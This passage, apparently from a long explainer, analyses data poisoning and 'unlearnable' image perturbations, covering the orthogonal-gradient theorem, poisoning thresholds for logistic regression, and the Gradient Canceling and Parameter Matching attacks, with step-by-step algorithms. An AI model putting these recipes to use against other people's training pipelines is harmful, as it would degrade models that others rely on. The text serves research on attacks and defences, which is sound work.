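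The individual differences in accuracy are noisy. Models trained on 5,000 clean images should differ only by chance, yet their accuracies range from 68.78% to 77.96%. Self-ensemble protection and autoregressive noise have identical clean-only figures at every share, so their comparisons use the same baseline runs. When Liu and colleagues ran PIL a second time at a share of 70%, accuracy was 83.72% instead of 87.18%. The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Across all eight methods and nine shares, training on the mixture gave higher accuracy than training on its clean subset alone in 61 of 72 comparisons.

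With 90% of the data perturbed by PIL, training on the mixture scored six points higher than training on the clean subset alone, which fits poorly with the conclusion that perturbed images "neither help nor hinder" learning from clean ones. But the extra training steps may explain much of this gain. With 40% of the images clean, resampling the clean subset to the size of the full dataset raised the baseline from 84.21% to 88.56%, while the two PIL mixtures at that share scored 88.43% and 89.71%. An exploiter could have got nearly all of the gain by training longer on the clean images alone.

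When 90% of the training images were perturbed with PIL, those 45,000 images were estimated to help the model less than 5,000 additional clean images would.

### The theorem

Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share, $L_c$ the average loss on the clean training images, and $L_u$ the average loss on the perturbed ones. The exploiter's program lowers the average over all images:

$$L(\theta)=\alpha L_u(\theta)+(1-\alpha)L_c(\theta).$$

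Write $g_c$ and $g_u$ for the gradients of $L_c$ and $L_u$. With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the steps, one training step changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta\big[\alpha g_u+(1-\alpha)g_c\big].$$

For a small step, the change in the clean loss is approximately the inner product of $g_c$ with the change in the parameters. (An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) This gives

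$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\big[\alpha\,g_c\cdot g_u+(1-\alpha)\|g_c\|^2\big].$$

Only the term $g_c\cdot g_u$ depends on the perturbed images. Liu and colleagues assume that it is zero throughout training, which means that the two gradients are orthogonal, or at right angles. Then

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta(1-\alpha)\|g_c\|^2.$$

Each training step changes the clean loss by as much as a step on the clean images alone would with the learning rate reduced from $\eta$ to $\eta(1-\alpha)$. The perturbed images only make this change smaller.

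The perturbed images slow learning from the clean ones, but this has little effect over a whole run. If a fifth of the images are clean, each step lowers the clean loss by a fifth as much as a step on clean images alone, but a pass over the mixture has five times as many steps. After the same number of passes, a model trained on the mixture should have made roughly the same progress on the clean images as a model trained only on them.

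### One step with numbers

Suppose a model has two parameters, the poisoned share is 80%, and the learning rate is 0.1. Let the clean gradient be $(2,0)$ and the perturbed gradient be $(0,3)$. Their inner product is $2\times0+0\times3=0$, so they are orthogonal.

The combined gradient is $0.8\times(0,3)+0.2\times(2,0)=(0.4,\,2.4)$, and the step changes the parameters by $(-0.04,\,-0.24)$. The clean loss depends only on the first parameter here, so it changes by about $2\times(-0.04)=-0.08$. Training on clean images alone would have lowered it by 0.4 at the full learning rate, or by 0.08 at a fifth of that rate. The change in the second parameter lowers the loss on the perturbed images and does not affect the clean loss.

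Now let the perturbed gradient be $(-1,3)$. The inner product is −2, and the clean loss changes by

$$-0.1\times\big[0.8\times(-2)+0.2\times4\big]=+0.08.$$

The step makes the model worse on clean images. If the perturbed gradient is instead $(1,3)$, the inner product is +2 and the clean loss falls by 0.24, three times as much as in the orthogonal case, so the perturbed images help reduce the clean loss.

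The clean loss rises whenever

$$g_c\cdot g_u<-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\|g_c\|^2.$$

This condition is easier to read in terms of the cosine between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both gradients are equally long, the clean loss rises only when the cosine is below −0.25 at a poisoned share of 80%, or below about −0.11 at 90%. At any share under 50%, gradients of equal length can't raise the clean loss even if they point in opposite directions. An owner who perturbs a minority of the images would need them to produce longer gradients than the clean ones do.

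### Testing the assumption

To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues trained networks on fully perturbed data and measured the cosine during the first ten epochs (passes through the training set). For each batch, they computed one gradient from the clean images and another from their perturbed versions. The table gives the average cosines.

| Perturbation | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
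|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 0.649 | −0.117 | 0.234 | 0.040 | −0.001 |
| Robust error-minimising | 0.694 | 0.997 | −0.193 | 0.348 | 0.006 |
| Targeted adversarial | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.395 | −0.017 |
| Synthetic | 0.695 | 0.205 | 0.066 | 0.002 | −0.093 |
| Neural tangent | 0.669 | 0.991 | 0.607 | −0.075 | −0.062 |
| Self-ensemble | 0.630 | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.330 | −0.047 |
| Autoregressive | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.341 | −0.039 |
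| PIL | 0.634 | 0.561 | 0.030 | 0.054 | −0.082 |

By the tenth epoch, all the cosines are close to zero, and Liu and colleagues consider the assumption empirically validated. But the theorem requires orthogonality at every step, and for five of the eight methods the cosine in the first epoch is above 0.99. With those methods, a perturbed image initially moves the parameters in almost the same direction as its clean version.

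A cosine of 1.000 may partly reflect how little the network has learned. If it still gives nearly the same answer for every image, the gradient depends mostly on the labels, which are identical in the two versions. But other evidence suggests that networks do learn real content early in training. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) reports that models first learn features of both the images and the perturbations, then quickly become trapped in learning the perturbations, starting in the layers nearest the input. The network likewise could recognise Huang's perturbed ships for a while before it lost the ability.

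Early alignment could also explain why mixtures tend to beat the clean subset alone. Under strict orthogonality, the two should do about equally well after the same number of passes. If the perturbed images push the model in a useful direction for the first few epochs, the mixture gets a head start. Alternatively, many small steps may train a better model than a few large ones. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

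A more basic limitation is that the measurements come from networks trained entirely on perturbed images, whereas the theorem is about networks trained on mixtures. A network trained only on perturbed images can label them from the pattern and fails on clean ones. A network trained on a mixture has to fit both, so it ends up with different parameters, and the cosine between the two gradients could be different too. The test also computes those gradients on two versions of the same photographs, while in a real mixture they come from different photographs.

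Even a cosine near zero can slow learning from the clean images, because the effect also depends on the share of perturbed images and the lengths of the gradients. If 90% of the images are perturbed and the gradients have equal length, the cosine of −0.093 measured for synthetic noise would cancel about 84% of the progress on the clean images. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since a network that has learned the shortcut has little loss left on the perturbed images, and their gradient is therefore short.

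*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* uses a different quantity to study mixtures, the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. The paper argues that perturbations can still raise this error when some images must stay clean. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method estimates the error on the training set, including the perturbed images. The increase could come from those images becoming ambiguous while clean test images stay just as easy to classify as before.

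### What the perturbed images do change

The theorem covers only the loss on clean training images, and two models with the same clean loss can differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues tested their models with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. When 90% of the data was perturbed by PIL, an attack that changed each pixel value by 1/255 reduced the mixed model's accuracy from 74.81% to 19.6%. The accuracy of the model trained on the clean subset fell only from 68.78% to 48.56%.

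The other methods had a similar effect. When half the training images were perturbed, the same attack lowered the accuracy of the mixed models by 9.6 to 25.4 points more than that of the clean-only models. The perturbed images therefore influenced the mixed models, although they hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images.

Liu and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a sign that the networks have become more linear, because this attack works best on models that respond linearly to small changes. They suggest that all unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave like simple ones. But the shortcut alone might explain the larger drop. When they added randomly chosen PIL perturbations to clean test images, a network trained on PIL data predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time. A network that relies on such faint patterns is easy to fool with small changes, whether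 or not it is linear overall.

### Perturbing a single class

When Liu and colleagues perturbed only the birds in CIFAR-10, the network stayed accurate and confident on the other nine classes, but its predictions for clean birds were uncertain and almost random. This is consistent with the theorem, because the clean part of the training set contains no birds, so a falling loss on that part reflects progress only on the other nine classes.

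Cai and colleagues repeated the test with their own perturbation and found that accuracy on birds dropped to nearly 0%, well below random guessing. A network that has seen the label "bird" only on images with the hidden pattern is likely to avoid that label for images without it. In both experiments, the damage was limited to the protected class, as in Huang's test.

### Why autoregressive noise did harm elsewhere

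Results with autoregressive noise are the main evidence against the idea that adding perturbed images never lowers accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that when 90% of the images were perturbed, accuracy fell from 81.01% with the clean subset alone to 76.13% with the mixture. Liu and colleagues used the published code for the same noise, at the same size, and found that accuracy rose from 77.96% to 79.55%. The noise is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, which probably comes from the training set-ups.

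Part of the difference between the two papers' results comes from their baselines. Liu's mixed model scores 1.5 points below Sandoval-Segura's clean-only model, while Sandoval-Segura's mixed models score above most of Liu's clean-only models on average. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues averaged four mixed models per setting, which makes their figures somewhat more dependable, although the error at this share was still 2.3 points.

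Both teams trained for 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth halfway through, while Liu and colleagues lowered it gradually along a cosine curve, but the average rates were almost the same, at about 0.055 and 0.05. The teams differed more in weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set it to 0.0005, five times the 0.0001 used by Liu and colleagues.

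This could matter because of the factor $(1-\alpha)$ in the theorem. In a mixture with 10% clean images, the clean gradient is scaled down to a tenth while weight decay keeps its full strength, so the decay is ten times as strong relative to the clean gradient as in clean-only training. The effective weight decay is 0.005 in Sandoval-Segura's set-up and 0.001 in Liu's. Strong decay may erase what the network learns from the few clean images faster than it can relearn it, so the perturbed images could do harm even if their gradients were orthogonal to the clean ones.

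Neither team tested this explanation, and it can't be complete. It would explain why all six perturbations lowered accuracy in Sandoval-Segura's experiment when 20% of the data was clean. But with 5% clean, autoregressive noise lowered accuracy by about 12 points while one of the older noises raised it by 1.5, even though weight decay was the same for both. Retraining on both mixtures at several levels of weight decay, with the clean subset repeated to equalise the number of steps, would show how much of the harm comes from the noise itself.

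## The minimum share of poisoned data needed to reach a bad model

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) chose a bad model and then calculated how much poisoned data it would take for training to produce it. Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach, starting with the gradients of perturbed images and working out where training leads.

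This work studies indiscriminate poisoning by an attacker who only adds samples. Because the original training data stays intact, the clean-subset baseline is the accuracy of ordinary training, and any drop below it is damage caused by the poison.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an earlier attack by the same researchers added 3% of poisoned data and changed the parameters of a small convolutional network by about 74% of their size, but accuracy fell by only 1.11 points. Overwriting the parameters directly, with a change of only 50%, lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. The researchers set out to explain this difference. Either the poisoning was badly optimised, or no small amount of poisoned data can make training produce the more harmful parameters.

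### Gradients that cancel

Training settles where the gradient over the whole training set is zero. Let $w$ be the parameters of the target model, the bad model that the attacker wants. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the clean samples at $w$, $g_p$ the average gradient of the poisoned ones, and $\alpha$ the poisoned share, as before. The target is reachable if the attacker can find poisoned samples for which

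$$(1-\alpha)\,g_c+\alpha\,g_p=0.$$

Dividing by $1-\alpha$ gives

$$g_c+r\,g_p=0,\qquad r=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the number of poisoned samples per clean one. Papers on added data usually report $r$, and papers on unlearnable examples report $\alpha$, the poisoned share of the training set. The two are nearly equal for small amounts, since adding 3% gives a share of 2.9%, but 100% means half the training set is poisoned when it refers to $r$ and all of it when it refers to $\alpha$.

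The two gradients must point in exactly opposite directions. If they were orthogonal, as Liu and colleagues assume, they could cancel only where the clean gradient is zero, and clean training could have produced a model there.

In a deep network, a zero gradient at the target parameters doesn't guarantee that training ends there, because many other parameter settings also have a zero gradient. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, doesn't have this problem, because its loss is convex and the gradient is zero only at the minimum.

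### The threshold for logistic regression

Write the label $y$ of a sample $x$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $t=y\,(w\cdot x)$. This number is positive when the model labels the sample correctly, and large when it does so confidently. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, and its gradient is

$$g=-\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{t}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot g=-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

The inner product $w\cdot g$ measures how the loss would change if all the parameters grew in proportion. It is positive for a sample the model misclassifies, because larger parameters would make the model more confident in its wrong prediction, and negative for a sample it classifies correctly. A bad model is confidently wrong about many clean samples, so the average of $w\cdot g$ over the clean data is usually positive, and training on clean data alone would then shrink the parameters.

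The poisoned samples have to offset this with negative values, and there is a limit to how negative they can be. When $t$ is small, the numerator is small. When $t$ is large, the model already labels the sample confidently and the gradient almost vanishes. The expression $t/(1+e^t)$ peaks at 0.2785, where $t$ is about 1.28 and the model gives the correct label a probability of 78%. (The exact peak is $\mathcal{W}(1/e)$, where Lambert's function $\mathcal{W}(z)$ is the solution $u$ of $ue^u=z$.)

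Taking the inner product of the cancellation condition with $w$ gives $w\cdot g_c=-r\,(w\cdot g_p)\le 0.2785\,r$, and therefore

$$r\ \ge\ \tau=\frac{w\cdot g_c}{0.2785}.$$

Below the threshold $\tau$, no set of poisoned samples can make training end at this target. If $w\cdot g_c$ is negative, $\tau$ is zero and any amount of poison is enough. For logistic regression, reaching the threshold is also sufficient if the attacker can choose samples without restriction.

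Suppose the target model labels 61% of the clean samples correctly, each with $t=2$, and mislabels the other 39%, each with $t=-1$. A correct sample contributes $-2/(1+e^2)=-0.238$ and a mislabelled one contributes $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$. The average is

$$w\cdot g_c=0.39\times0.731-0.61\times0.238\approx0.14,$$

and the threshold is $0.14/0.2785\approx0.50$. With 10,000 clean samples, the attacker needs about 5,000 poisoned ones, a third of the whole, since $0.50/1.50\approx0.33$.

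All 5,000 poisoned samples can be copies of $x=9.13\,g_c$ with the label $+1$. Then $t=9.13\times0.14\approx1.28$, and each copy's gradient is $-9.13\,g_c/4.59\approx-1.99\,g_c$. Multiplied by the ratio of 0.50, this gradient cancels $g_c$.

Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on a set of 200 points in the plane, using target models that mislabel every point. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to zero once the ratio reached the threshold, but not below it.

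### Why least-squares regression has no threshold

Least-squares regression predicts a number instead of a class. Its loss is $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$, and the gradient, $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, can have any size and direction. Suppose the model has one parameter, the target is $w=2$, and the attacker can add one sample to 1,000 clean ones. If the clean samples' average gradient at the target is 1, the added sample needs a gradient of −1,000 to cancel their sum. A sample with $x=1$ and $y=1002$ has that gradient. Any share of poisoned data above zero is therefore enough to reach any target.

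When Lu and colleagues attacked a small regression problem, they reached the target at every poisoning ratio they tried, but the fewer poisoned points they used, the further those points lay from the real data. An exploiter could easily spot such outliers.

### The same accuracy at a lower threshold

The threshold applies to one set of parameters, and other parameters may be just as bad but easier to reach. Halving all the parameters of a logistic regression model makes it less confident but leaves every predicted label unchanged, because only the sign of $w\cdot x$ decides the label. In the example above, the values of $t$ become 1 and −0.5, and the average falls from 0.14 to about −0.04. The threshold drops from 0.50 to zero, although the model still gets the same 39% of the samples wrong.

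Lu and colleagues found that halving the target parameters on MNIST reduced the threshold for logistic regression from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from adding 3% of poisoned data rose from 22.97 points to 44.11.

The threshold for one bad model can be higher than the minimum amount of poison needed to cause a given loss of accuracy. That minimum is the lowest threshold among all models that are bad enough, and searching through all of them may be infeasible. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) warns similarly about lower bounds calculated for particular target models. The same caution applies to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), which uses the threshold to estimate how much poison an attack on a single test image needs.

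### More classes and deeper networks

With $c$ classes, $\mathcal{W}((c-1)/e)$ replaces 0.2785. For ten classes it is about 1.10, which makes the threshold about four times lower. Reaching the threshold is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The same holds for neural networks. The last layer is a linear model applied to the earlier layers' features, so its gradients must satisfy the condition, but the gradients of the earlier layers must also cancel.

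Lu and colleagues report thresholds calculated with the two-class constant because these predicted their experimental results better, but the thresholds are not proven minimums. For their ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, the reported threshold is 1.29 poisoned samples per clean one, or 56% of the training data. The proven minimum is about 0.33, or 25%.

### Gradient Canceling

To construct the poison, Lu and colleagues refined an older attack and called the result Gradient Canceling. It works like this:

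1. Train a model on clean data, then change its parameters directly, within a size limit, so that its accuracy drops. The result is the target model.
2. Compute the average clean gradient $g_c$ at the target.
3. Copy a random selection of clean images, with their correct labels, as the starting poison.
4. Compute the poison's average gradient $g_p$ at the target, and the squared length of $g_c+r\,g_p$.
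5. Change the pixels of the poisoned images slightly in the direction that makes this length smaller, and leave the labels alone. If the pixel values have to stay in the normal range, clip them.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 1,000 rounds.

The target, which is related to Zhe and Sakuma's destination model, stays fixed, so the attacker never has to retrain a model inside the loop. A larger change to the parameters usually makes a worse model but also raises the threshold. Lu and colleagues prepared several candidate targets and picked the most harmful one that the attack could still approximately reach.

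*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) introduced the earlier attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which uses no target. One network generates poisoned images while a second stands in for the exploiter's model, and each update of the generator takes into account how the second network would respond. TGDA took 162 hours for a ResNet-18 and lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points with 3% added data. Adding the same amount of data with wrong labels lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points, and an attack adapted from one aimed at single test samples lowered it by 2.05.

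The next table compares the two attacks by how many accuracy points are lost after retraining from scratch. Percentages of added data are relative to the clean data, so at 100% the added data makes up half the training set. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Target: points lost | Reported threshold | Canceling, 3% | Canceling, 10% | Canceling, 100% | TGDA, 3% | TGDA, 100% |
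|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 | 8.97 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 | 5.49 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 | 17.21 |
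| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 | 14.33 |

When Lu and colleagues added as much poison as the threshold requires, the ResNet-18 lost 19.98 points, close to the target's 21.69. When they added only 3%, far below even the proven threshold, it still lost 13.73 points, nearly two-thirds of the target's loss, because training ended at a bad model other than the target. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a smaller amount of poison can do.

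Part of the damage on MNIST came from images with pixel values outside the normal range, which ordinary image files cannot store. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values, the losses at 3% poisoning fell from about 23 points to 11.28 for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 3.25 for the three-layer network, and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional network.

Later work also makes the CIFAR-10 result look less secure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, report that Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Clipping might explain some of the gap, but it only roughly halved the damage on MNIST, which isn't enough to reduce a 14-point loss to one point. Their attacker replaces clean samples instead of adding to them, but that can't explain the gap either, since Lu and colleagues found replacement slightly more harmful on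 MNIST.

### Later attacks on neural networks

Engstrom and colleagues' own attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 78%. It tackles the owner's two-level problem directly by computing a metagradient, which measures how the finished model's loss would change with each pixel of the training data. Computing it requires working backwards through the entire training run. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the program saves some and repeats parts of the training to recover the rest. If it splits the run into ten segments at each stage, each metagradient for a 1,000-step run takes the equivalent of four training runs.

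With ordinary training set-ups, the metagradients were often infinite or useless, so Engstrom and colleagues modified the training, for example by widening the network and scaling down its outputs. The attacker also knows the exploiter's learning algorithm. A photographer cannot choose how a company trains its model, so the 14-point drop is better read as a sign of what poisoned data can do in favourable conditions.

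*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes an even more powerful attacker, who sees the model's current parameters at every training step, works out a harmful gradient, and then searches for images that produce it. When 1% of each batch was poisoned and the model was trained with plain gradient descent, three of four training runs collapsed. The same attack failed with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the gradients. The best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3% with 1% of each batch poisoned, and to 62.1% with 20%. The attack also grew weaker the more closely the poisoned images had to resemble real ones. An owner who uploads each picture once could not carry it out, because it needs new poisoned images at every training step.

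The share needed can also depend on the number of parameters. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that poisoners can steer a linear model to any parameters they choose if it has at least $169\,H^2/P^2$ parameters, where $H$ is the number of honest samples and $P$ the number of poisoned ones. With one poisoned sample for every ten honest ones, that is 16,900 parameters, and with one for every hundred it is 1.69 million. The result concerns training methods that replace the average gradient with a more robust summary, such as the geometric median, so it doesn't contradict Lu's threshold. It also assumes that poisoners choose their own labels, which a photographer can't do.

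Some datasets are also easier to poison than others. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) relates a dataset's vulnerability to the distance between its classes, compared with their spread and with how far poisoned points can move the boundary between them. A tentative extension to neural networks applies these measures to the features of a network trained on clean data. By these measures, CIFAR-10 is more vulnerable than MNIST, which agrees with the results for convolutional networks at 3% in the table. In another comparison, the measures failed to predict which dataset would suffer more.

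### From free samples to perturbed photographs

The poisoned shares in experiments on unlearnable examples are often far above Lu's thresholds. If 80% of the exploiter's images are perturbed, the ratio of poisoned to clean images is 4, about three times the threshold of 1.29 reported for the ResNet-18 target. Yet at that share, the perturbations in Liu's experiments mostly failed to lower accuracy below the clean-subset baseline. For this target at least, the failure can't be due to too small a poisoned share.

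The limit on perturbation size is a more likely obstacle. The threshold assumes that the attacker can use any sample, but an owner can use only images within, say, 8/255 of her own photographs, so she can produce a smaller range of gradients. She still cannot reach any target model that an unrestricted attacker cannot reach, and meeting the threshold no longer guarantees that she can reach the others.

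The restriction can be severe in logistic regression, where the gradient of a sample is the sample multiplied by a number. A perturbation of 8/255 can change how confidently the target model labels an image, and so the length of its gradient, but it hardly changes the gradient's direction. The single poisoned sample in the worked example was a multiple of the clean gradient, which is a weighted sum of all the clean images and need not look like a photograph.

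*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates bounds on the parameters that training can reach when the size of the changes to the data is limited. In a test on household electricity data, an attacker could change 2,000 samples by at most 0.02 per input value. Even attacks aimed at moving particular parameters left those parameters close to their values from clean training.

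Deep networks may give the owner more freedom. In Liu's measurements, perturbations of similar size turned the gradients of perturbed images from almost parallel to almost perpendicular to the clean gradients. To cancel the clean gradients, they would have to turn twice as far, until they pointed the opposite way. But Liu measured these gradients during ordinary training on perturbed data, whereas the owner only needs them to oppose the clean gradients at the bad model she has chosen. Whether small perturbations can achieve that depends on which bad model she picks.

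## How the Parameter Matching Attack works

In the Parameter Matching Attack, the owner first trains a bad model on clean images plus her own images with wrong labels. She then perturbs her correctly labelled images so that training on them moves a model towards the bad model's parameters. Yu Zhe and Jun Sakuma published the method in July 2024 and revised it in March 2025. *Parameter Matching Attack* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024) and their later paper (Zhe and Sakuma) differ in how they choose the wrong labels and compare the two models.

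### Why clean images get in the owner's way

When the exploiter has clean images, his training lowers the loss on them, while the owner wants the finished model to have a high loss on clean images in general. Let $C(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ over the whole distribution of clean images. If the exploiter has many clean images, their total loss is roughly $M\,C(\theta)$, so his training solves something close to

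$$\min_{\theta}\Big[M\,C(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\Big],$$

and the owner wants $C$ to be as large as possible at the solution. The inner problem lowers the quantity that the outer problem raises. With full perturbation, $M$ is zero and the conflict disappears.

Zhe and Sakuma offer this as a "high-level hypothesis" for why earlier methods have so little effect on mixed data. They are referring to methods that tackle the two-level problem, such as neural tangent generalization attacks and Deep Confuse, which trains a network to generate the perturbations. They report that simple extensions of these methods to mixed data were not effective enough.

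The hypothesis is plausible for those methods, although Yu and Sakuma say the conflict is only partial. A network can have a low loss on the clean images it trained on and a high loss on new ones, and the owner can try to widen that gap. The hypothesis can't explain why synthetic or autoregressive noise fails in mixtures, because neither method tries to raise the clean loss. Another criticism in the 2024 version fits these two methods better. Yu and Sakuma object that earlier methods ignore the exploiter's clean images and pursue an indirect goal, such as a shortcut or a vanishing gradient, in the hope that this will lower accuracy.

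### Training the destination model

The remedy is to replace the owner's goal. Instead of raising the clean loss, she tries to bring the exploiter's parameters close to those of a destination model, which she trains herself:

$$\theta_{\text{des}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x}_j;\theta),\,\tilde{y}_j\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i;\theta),\,g(y_i)\big)\Big].$$

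The clean stand-ins $\tilde{x}_j$ keep their correct labels. Her own images $x_i$ carry no perturbation, but the function $g$ gives each of them a wrong label. Her new problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ d\big(\theta^*(\delta),\,\theta_{\text{des}}\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of parameters, and $\theta^*(\delta)$ is still the model that the exploiter gets by training on the mixture.

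The destination's training set differs from the exploiter's only in the owner's images, which have wrong labels in the destination's set and perturbations in the exploiter's. The owner is not allowed to change labels, so she looks for pixel changes that affect training the way a wrong label would.

At the destination, the gradients from the clean images and the mislabelled ones cancel. If her perturbed images produced the same gradient there as the mislabelled ones, the exploiter's training could also settle at that point. Lu and colleagues use this condition to define a reachable model.

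Zhe and Sakuma argue that the new problem has no directly conflicting parts, since the outer level no longer includes the clean loss. This is true of the formula, but the exploiter's clean images still pull on his model exactly as they did before. The choice of destination probably helps more than the change of formula. The destination model trained on clean images with correct labels, so it fits them as well as it can, and a network large enough to memorise both sets of images would have almost no gradient left on either. The owner therefore has a weaker pull to overcome than she would at a randomly damaged model.

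Imitating the effect of a wrong label by changing pixels is still difficult. In logistic regression, a wrong label reverses the direction of an image's gradient, and small perturbations hardly change that direction. The imitation is easier in deep networks, because their early layers can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features that reach the last layer. The remaining difficulty may explain why the method needs larger perturbations than older ones.

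### Which wrong labels to use

In the 2024 version, $g$ shifts every class to the next one in the list, so every cat image the owner publishes is relabeled "deer". If she owns 40% of the images, 60% of all cat images are still labeled "cat", and a network that learns the more common label will classify cats correctly, whereas at 60% the more common label is "deer". The destination's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.3% at a poisoned share of 40% to 3.3% at 60%. Yu and Sakuma conclude that the attack needs a share of at least 40%, because below that the destination is too accurate to do any harm.

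If the majority argument is right, the real switch should come at 50%. At 40%, the destination was already a fairly good model, but models trained on the perturbed mixture scored a few points lower. Closeness to the destination therefore can't fully explain the damage, at least at that share.

The revised version gives each of the owner's images a random wrong label, with every wrong class equally likely. Zhe and Sakuma cite research on label noise that found such labels effective at lowering a model's accuracy. But with ten classes, the correct label stays the most common for longer, until the owner's share of the data reaches 90%. At a share of 80%, a fifth of the cat pictures are still labeled "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 9% of them.

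A network that learned only the general trend from such data would still classify most images correctly. The destination is a bad model only if it memorises the wrong labels of individual pictures. Suppose it memorised all of them and then gave every new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If that training picture always showed the same kind of object as the new one, the model would be right about 20% of the time at a share of 80%, and 60% of the time at a share of 40%. So with random labels, the destination should get worse gradually as the share rises. How bad it gets depends on the surrogate's size and how long it is trained.

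Both versions also mention a model with random weights as a possible target. Such a model guesses at random, but the clean images would produce a large gradient at those weights, so the perturbed images would have to keep the exploiter's model at weights that ordinary training moves away from almost immediately.

The method doesn't require the destination to be inaccurate. Yu and Sakuma suggest that an attacker could choose one that treats groups of people unfairly or leaks private information about its training data, but they leave both ideas to future work.

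### The algorithm, line by line

The new problem is still too expensive to solve exactly, so the algorithm trains two models side by side and adjusts the perturbations along the way. One of them, the simulated model, stands in for the exploiter's and has parameters $\theta_t$ after $t$ steps. The other is the destination model, with parameters $\theta^{\text{des}}_t$. Both use the surrogate's architecture $F'$, which in most of the experiments is a small convolutional network with three layers. The revised version works like this:

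1. Give every image of the owner's a starting perturbation, and give both models starting parameters.
2. Draw a batch of clean stand-ins and a batch of the owner's images, and look up the current perturbations of the latter.
3. Train the simulated model for one step on the stand-ins and the perturbed images, all with correct labels.
4. Train the destination model for one step on the same stand-ins and the same images of the owner's, without perturbations and with wrong labels.
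5. Compute the distance between the two models, and how that distance would change with each pixel value of the perturbed images.
6. Move each pixel value a fixed amount in the direction that shrinks the distance.
7. Cut the total change back to the size limit, and clip the result to the range of valid pixel values.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 a set number of times, then return to step 2 with new batches.

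Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F'(x+\delta;\theta_t),\,y\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(F'(\tilde{x};\theta_t),\,\tilde{y}\big)\Big],$$

$$\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}=\theta^{\text{des}}_t-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F'(x;\theta^{\text{des}}_t),\,g(y)\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(F'(\tilde{x};\theta^{\text{des}}_t),\,\tilde{y}\big)\Big].$$

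The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters, and $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ stand for whole batches. When the run ends, the owner publishes her images with their final perturbations and throws both models away.

### The normalised distance

Step 5 divides the squared distance between the two models by the squared length of the destination's latest move:

$$d=\frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_t\|^2}.$$

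For example, suppose that models have a single parameter and the destination moves from 1.0 to 0.8. If the simulated model lands at 1.1, the distance is $(0.8-1.1)^2/(0.8-1.0)^2=0.09/0.04=2.25$. If it lands at 0.9, the distance is $0.01/0.04=0.25$. If the simulated model also started at 1.0, a distance of 1 would mean that it had not moved. In the first case it has moved away from 0.8, and in the second it has moved halfway there.

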